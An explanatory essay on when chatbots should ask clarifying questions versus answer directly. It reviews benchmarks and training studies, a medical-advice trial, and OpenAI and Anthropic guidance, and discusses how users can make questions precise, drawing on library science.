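The share of fault-free conversations counts all faults equally, so a needless question is as bad as a wrong answer. That might be about right for a quiz question, but not for a question about a taxi driver's licence. Dutta and colleagues also say that their three counts may not capture how dissatisfied a real user would be. The table shows that a model told to ask clarifying questions will ask many useless ones, but we can only guess how much people would mind.

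### Estimating ambiguity by sampling

A chatbot could estimate p by producing several replies to the same question and seeing how far they disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, sets out the basic method:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "31 March" and "the last day of March" count as one.
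3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. With natural logarithms, it is 1.03 when the groups of answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.39 when they have shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The cost rule can be applied without the entropy, because the share of the largest group is already an estimate of p.

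A chatbot's answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous or because the chatbot doesn't know the answer. If it has never seen the council's rules, for example, it might give three different dates for parking permits, and asking the resident what they meant wouldn't help. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tried to separate these two causes with a method called IntentSim. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. Disagreement among those replies should reflect what users might mean, not what the model doesn't know.

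When the model had to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% of the simulated users meant the back of a car and 40% meant a box or suitcase. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations. With L at 0.5, the cost rule puts the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. But ten replies give only a rough estimate. Even if 80% of real users mean one thing, all ten simulated users will agree about 11% of the time.

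Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models, all long out of date. They allowed each model to ask about only a tenth of the inputs. Choosing those inputs at random would give about a tenth of the improvement available from asking about all of them, and choosing with IntentSim gave between 6% and 24%, depending on the model and the task. Zhang and Choi say in their abstract that IntentSim doubles the gain from random choice, but it did so in only one of the six combinations of model and task. They also calculated how often an input that would benefit from clarification got a higher ambiguity score than one that wouldn't. The rate for IntentSim was 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Sampling answers, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, was nearly as good.

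The method still doesn't help with a newer model. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate eight replies and ask a clarifying question only if the entropy was above 0.5, 29.6% of its AmbigQA conversations were free of faults, compared with 31.8% with no method. Results on their two other sets of questions, about database queries and charts, changed by less than a point. One possible reason is that a model that generates only one reading of a question will also simulate users who all mean that reading.

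A more basic limit for an operator like the council is that simulated users reflect the text the model learned from, which may not show what the council's own residents mean. For a few weeks, the chatbot could ask everyone which renewal they mean, and the council could count the replies.

Real users tend to favour some readings of a question over others, which affects how much a clarifying question helps. Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and the user's answer, and its accuracy on AmbigQA rose by 18 points when every reading counted equally. The gain was only 10 points when they weighted the readings by what the original annotators had taken the questions to mean.

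*CLAM* (2022) offers a simpler alternative to sampling. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar showed a model a few labelled examples and asked it whether a question was ambiguous, a method they called highly reliable. Su and Cardie found that later models labelled questions poorly, which suggests that the method works less well on ordinary search questions.

### Choosing a reply when the goal is hidden

The cost rule covers one question and one decision, whereas Herlihy and colleagues treat the whole conversation as a partially observed decision process. The user has a goal, the chatbot has only what the user has written about it, and each reply may reveal more. The best policy leaves users best off by the end of the conversation, so it can be right for the chatbot not to answer in its first turn.

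First replies can be sorted into refusals, direct answers, hedges that cover many possibilities, clarifying replies with up to three questions, and "interrogation" with more than three. If a user asks, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?", a direct answer would be "Yes, it is!", while a clarifying reply would ask what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. In a test with GPT-4, simulated users wanted a film that met up to four conditions but mentioned only some of them. Asking a clarifying question scored zero in the first turn but led to better recommendations in the second turn than answering immediately did, especially when the user had mentioned one condition or none. Hedging scored lower than answering directly because the score was averaged over all the recommended films, including the irrelevant ones.

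Herlihy and colleagues then tried two ways of choosing the reply. The first was an instruction to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't mentioned them. In the second, a program found the five past requests most similar to each new one, looked up how well each kind of reply had worked for them, and chose the kind with the best average. Both beat GPT-4's normal behaviour on vague requests and made little difference on complete ones, and the second did slightly better. An operator with enough rated conversations could use the second method without estimating p, L or k. But the simulated users always answered, and truthfully, and the only drawback the researchers measured was the length of the chatbot's reply.

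### What RegretBench measures

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, put a price on whole conversations. Their benchmark, RegretBench, contains 6,287 ambiguous questions and 377 requests for product recommendations. A program picks one of the possible readings, GPT-5 Nano plays a user who has that reading in mind, and the model can ask for up to five turns before it commits itself. The score is

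reward = success − cost − penalties,

where success is 1 if the model ends up with the right reading and 0 if not, the cost depends on how much text the model produces, and the penalties are for such things as questions that don't help to separate the readings.

Regret is the difference between a model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible readings and the details that distinguish them. Ta and colleagues divide regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A result of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did only as well as the best immediate answer.

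| | Right reading | Questioning turns | Reward | Regret, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right reading equally often, but Scout took nearly twice as many turns and, by this measure, gained almost nothing over answering at once. K2-Think did very badly, mostly because it wrote so much text. Its text incurred a penalty of more than 1 per questioning turn, compared with about 0.1 for Gemini. The benchmark penalizes the model's words but not the user's effort, so its ranking could change with a realistic k.

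The design also favours asking, because Ta and colleagues removed questions with one dominant reading and made all the remaining readings equally likely. Based on the published figures, an immediate answer would earn roughly 0.4 and the planner nearly 1. Wrong answers carry no penalty here, so L is zero, and the cost rule would allow a question with a cost of up to about 0.6. The margin would be smaller on a public website where most people mean the same thing.

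RegretBench gives some idea of how unclear replies affect the value of asking. When the simulated user was vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.0 questioning turns instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. When the user contradicted themselves, its scaled regret was 1.00, so it did no better than if it had not asked. Llama 4 Maverick was less affected, finding the right reading about 77% of the time with every kind of user, though it also needed more turns with the difficult ones.

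Asking clarifying questions wasn't worthwhile in product search either. The best of three models had a scaled regret of 0.99 and the worst had 2.01. It may be harder to learn a shopper's preferences in a few questions than to learn which of two people with the same name someone means.

### Can training teach a model when to ask?

Models rarely ask clarifying questions by default, and when told to ask, they do so indiscriminately. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to judge when to ask. They started with 4,930 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each. One request was "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first version removed the purpose and began "Work on this article". The second also removed the details, leaving "Help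 me work on this article". They set aside 250 requests, with both vaguer versions of each, for testing. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a clarifying question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

The training worked like this:

1. A strong model that could see the missing details wrote several possible questions for each stage of a conversation.
2. A simulated user answered each question, revealing a detail only if the question asked about it.
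3. A program scored each question by how many details it had brought out and how complete the final answer was likely to be, with a deduction for every turn.
4. The model being trained, Qwen3.5-27B, learned to favour the questions that had scored better than the alternatives at the same stage.

The deduction for each turn serves as k, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues advise developers to adjust such settings for each application. The table shows how often different versions of the model asked clarifying questions. UoT is an existing method that plans questions while the model is running, and the imitation model learned only by copying the best conversations.

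| | Purpose missing | Purpose and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| UoT | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained by comparing questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

When instructed to ask clarifying questions, the model did so slightly more often for complete requests than for those that lacked only a purpose. Suppose the council received 1,000 questions, 200 of them as vague as those in the middle column. The instructed model would ask for clarification on about 437 questions, 78% of which were already clear. The model trained by comparing questions would ask for clarification on about 224, of which 19% were already clear.

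Training also improved the answers, but asking questions may not explain all of the improvement. Zhang, Bao and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well each final answer covered what the user wanted. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 on requests that didn't state a purpose. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, even though the model hardly ever asked about them and had nothing to find out. The training seems to have taught the model to use the details in a request more fully. That could account for about half of the improvement on the vaguest requests and perhaps all of it on the others.

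The training carried over only partly to a different kind of question. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A Gemma model with the same training did so 34.4% of the time. The simulated users were also cooperative, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues expect smaller gains with people who give partial answers or change the subject.

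A developer may not want to fix k during training, because hurried and careful customers need different treatment. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), by Berant and colleagues, describes training a model under varying costs and including the current cost in its input. An operator could change that cost to make it ask more or fewer questions without retraining the model.

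Agents working alone on long tasks may ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks, such as repairing code and using office software, and let agents question a simulated user. On one set of tasks, being able to ask raised the share that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in at least one of three attempts from 47% to 78%. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions and its average progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its progress rose by 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, so many of the others were probably worth little. Pu and colleagues say that interruptions also use up time, attention and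 trust, but they didn't measure these effects.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In terms of the cost rule, the model should pay attention to L, since deleting files does far more harm than tidying them into the wrong folder.

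The Model Spec also covers stated assumptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of an earlier version, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines, which are the easiest rules to override. OpenAI says that most of the document consists of guidelines, which developers and users can replace with their own instructions. A council could therefore tell a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to always ask which renewal a resident means, or to always list all three rules.

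Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over "strict rules and decision procedures", which would include a fixed threshold for asking. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any rule itself, and to find the best action where a rule would fail. This approach lets Claude account for the difference in L between a library card and a taxi licence, but makes it harder for an operator to predict when Claude will ask. The OpenAI guideline is more specific, though its phrase "when appropriate" also leaves the decision to the model.

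Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked clarifying questions at low rates, but their test recorded only whether a model's first reply was a question or an answer. An answer that stated its assumption, as OpenAI's guideline recommends, counted the same as one that guessed without saying so, so the low rates don't show that the models ignore this guidance.

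## How far can users make their own questions precise?

Users often know which detail their question is missing and can add it in a few words, without waiting for the chatbot to ask. Suppose a taxi driver wants to renew a licence that the council granted on 12 November 2025. The council usually takes two weeks to process a renewal and never more than four. The table starts from "When do I need to renew?" and adds one detail at a time.

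| Kind of detail | What the driver adds | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact term | "my taxi licence" | The parking permit and the library card |
| Scope | "the one from 12 November 2025" | Licences from any other date |
| Purpose | "I can't afford a day off the road" | The day the licence runs out, 12 November 2026, because the new one has to arrive by then |
| Standard of judgement | "allow for the longest the council might take" | 29 October, which is early enough only if processing takes the usual two weeks |
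| Form of answer | "give me one date" | A guide to the renewal procedure |

The answer is now 15 October 2026. A driver who stopped after the second addition would get 12 November, the licence's correct expiry date, but anyone who waited until then to apply could lose up to four weeks' work.

In Terp's *How to Chat ... With a Bot* (2025), the computational journalism researcher Naeemul Hassan suggests using the reporter's checklist of who, what, when, where, why and how. The checklist would prompt the driver to make the first three additions, but probably not to add the standard of judgement. Hassan also advises leaving a question open when you only want ideas, such as "artsy options" for a trip to Italy. A constraint rules out readings even if the user would have liked the answers, so it helps only people who know what they want.

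### Ask for questions or for assumptions?

A user who doesn't know what to add can ask the chatbot for help by writing "Before you answer, ask me what you need to know" or "Answer, then list what you assumed."

The first suits people who have the details but don't realise they matter. The driver might never think to mention working every day, but could easily say so if asked. But models told to ask questions tend to ask too many, as GPT-5.4 did. The driver could therefore allow at most three questions, and only ones whose answers would change the advice.

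The second gives the driver a date immediately and an assumption to check: "I assumed you want the day the licence runs out." The check works only if the driver can tell that the assumption is wrong. A driver who has never heard of processing times may accept that line. A list of assumptions also leaves out any that the model fails to notice, and the driver can miss the important one if the list is long. It is better to ask for the assumptions that would change the answer most.

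Both requests take little effort to try, but the user still has to judge which details matter. Librarians described how hard this is long before people could ask chatbots questions.

### How librarians negotiate a question

In 1968 the librarian Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described how a reader's need turns into a question. He distinguished four stages:

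1. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the reader can't put into words.
2. The conscious need is a rambling, ambiguous description in the reader's mind.
3. The formalised need is a clear statement of what the reader wants to know.
4. The compromised need is the question as the reader puts it to the library, recast to fit what the reader thinks the library can supply.

Librarians usually hear the fourth version first. According to Taylor, they use their skill to work back to the third or even the second, and then plan a search. He interviewed librarians in specialised libraries at length and identified five things they try to find out: the subject, the reader's purpose, the reader's background, how the request fits the library's own files, and what kind of answer the reader will accept. He called these filters, though they are more like an interviewer's checklist than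 the filters that operators build.

Taylor thought the user's purpose was probably the most important of the five filters. He wrote that people often can't define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it. One reader who asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* was working on a company proposal about commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed, which led to a search on rat repellents. Their questions were clear but didn't describe what they needed. Taylor suggested that people ask very specific questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance.

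Users can ask a precise question that doesn't match what they need. If a resident asks for the address of the licensing office, a classifier that looks for vagueness will let the question through. But the resident may want to renew a licence and not know that the council accepts applications online.

Taylor relied on the librarians' own accounts and acknowledged that nobody had quantitative data on these negotiations. Librarians may remember the surprising cases better than the many readers who just wanted a magazine. He had also chosen specialised libraries partly because their readers brought substantial questions. One librarian recommended "eternal suspicion" of what people ask for, but users would find that tiresome in a chatbot that mostly answers simple questions, such as when a renewal is due.

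### Can people specify what they don't know?

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that people generally can't specify the information they need. A person notices that they don't know enough to solve a problem, which Belkin and colleagues called an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK. The person often can't say exactly what would fill the gap without already having the missing knowledge.

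The search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched a request. Belkin and colleagues thought this rested on two doubtful assumptions: that users can state every relevant aspect of their problem, and that a request resembles the document that would answer it. But a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what the user doesn't know. A driver who has never heard of processing times won't use the words on the council's page about them.

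Belkin and colleagues proposed asking users to describe their problem instead, in two or three paragraphs. A program would turn the description into a network linking words that occurred close together. The system would then choose a search method to suit the network, show the user a document, explain the choice, and adjust its picture of the problem based on the user's reaction.

They had not yet built this system. In their preliminary study, they judged intuitively, without comparing search methods, that ordinary matching seemed appropriate for only 2 of 35 people's problems. They started from the premise that needs can't be fully specified, which the study didn't test. They accepted that some people do know exactly what to ask for, as someone who wants to know when parking permits expire probably does.

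Today's chatbots readily accept a description of a problem. The driver could write, "I drive a taxi, my licence runs out on 12 November and I'm abroad from 10 October until the end of the month. What should I do?" Although the driver hasn't asked about processing times, a chatbot with the council's rules could work out that the driver should apply before the trip. Users who can't supply an exact term or a standard may do best to describe their situation and purpose.

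### A trial with 1,298 people

Users still need some knowledge to decide which parts of a situation to describe. A randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested whether members of the public could get good medical advice from chatbots. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults each played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios. They had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

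The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group, the control, relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
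| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of the cases.

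Missing details explain part of this. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only some of the information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but those details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

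These numbers don't show how many failures came from missing details, because some of the 16 conversations may have ended well, but the averages give a rough limit. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time with the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, a loss of 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Even if participants' omissions caused the entire 26-point loss, more than half of the total loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Participants had to pick that condition out of an average of 2.2 suggestions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Fuller questions might have produced clearer replies, so the two losses aren't entirely separate.

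The models also caused some of the first loss. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Neither could have known which wording would get the right advice.

The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. OpenAI told the reporter that it had phased out its model from the trial and that current ChatGPT models ask a follow-up question about six times as often. That is the company's own figure, and without the starting rate it isn't clear how often they now ask. Bean and colleagues say it is uncertain whether newer models' better medical scores will carry over to real users.

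When the researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did well on different scenarios than people did. Most of the research described earlier on clarifying questions relied on simulated users, so it may overestimate how well people will do.

### Details that arrive one at a time

A user may supply every detail, but over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a math problem about a boy who needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, although 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked how long he would take to get ready, then revealed the other facts at most one per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must later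 correct that to five.

When an instruction was split into pieces and sent over several messages, the 15 models, which ranged from small ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than when they received the original instruction. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the pieces over several messages, not from rewording the instruction. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to reduce performance.

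The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models often gave a full answer too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied them.

They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything you have told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. Their figures for GPT-4o on four of the tasks show why the new conversation matters:

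| How GPT-4o received the details | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again in a last message | 76.6% |

Repeating everything in the same conversation recovered about half of the loss. Starting again with a complete message avoided nearly all of it.

The loss would probably be much smaller for the council's renewal question. Laban and colleagues expect it mainly in complex tasks where each new detail changes the whole answer, and they found no clear loss when two models translated a document a few sentences at a time. They think the true loss is probably greater than they measured, because their simulated users always revealed everything eventually and real users may not.

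The finding also suggests that, for a long task, having the model ask questions first is safer than having it answer and then list its assumptions, though nobody compared the two here. A model that answers first puts a possibly wrong answer into the conversation, and it may keep relying on that answer after the user corrects it. After correcting an assumption, a user can also paste the complete question into a new chat.

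### Have newer models fixed this?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and reports that the problem persists, though these models are no longer the latest either.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because a model fills in whatever a user leaves out with what an average user would mean, and a larger model is only better at predicting that. Their evidence is that strong and weak models in the original study lost about the same proportion of their scores. They put this loss at about 60%, but that is roughly the share the models kept, so the actual loss was roughly 40%.

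Their argument fits the early messages, when the user hasn't yet revealed all the facts. It explains less about the final answer, because by then every fact is in the conversation, and models have little trouble when the same facts come in one message. Liu and colleagues' other suggestion explains the final answer better. They say models often take a user's next fragment as approval of the previous answer when the user meant to correct it.

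Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model answers. It uses written lessons drawn from failed conversations paired with complete instructions that succeeded. One lesson is that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. They report that this recovers much of the lost performance. In effect, the mediator consolidates the conversation for users, which Laban and colleagues recommend they do themselves. But a real user who never manages to write a complete instruction would leave the system no successful example to learn from.

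### Who should do the work?

The case for teaching users is that only they know some of the facts. A chatbot can't tell from the council's rules that the driver is going abroad. Users who learn to put all the details in one message can also do so with any chatbot, even one that its operator has set up badly. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that this habit is well worth having for complex tasks.

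Telling people to "be specific" is less useful when they don't know which facts matter. Doctors spend years learning to recognise the relevant symptoms, and patients don't have that training. Bean told the reporter that the burden shouldn't necessarily fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Users may also not realise that anything is missing. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, found that non-experts often seemed to expect the system to share knowledge that it didn't have. She concluded that the products need better design.

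Liu and colleagues object that users expect an immediate answer and don't want repeated questions. That is a fair objection to a chatbot that asks every user about every detail, but the council can make the grant date the only required field and supply the processing time itself. The council has to set this up only once, whereas otherwise every driver would have to learn which details matter.

It therefore seems reasonable to expect users to state their goal and the facts they have, and to expect the system to identify what else the answer depends on. In medicine, the system's share of this work is much larger. Better questions from the chatbot wouldn't be enough, though, because many participants in the trial had a relevant condition on their screens and left it out of their answer. A follow-up trial could give half its participants a chatbot that has to ask about the location, severity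 and timing of symptoms before it advises, and then ends with one clear recommendation.
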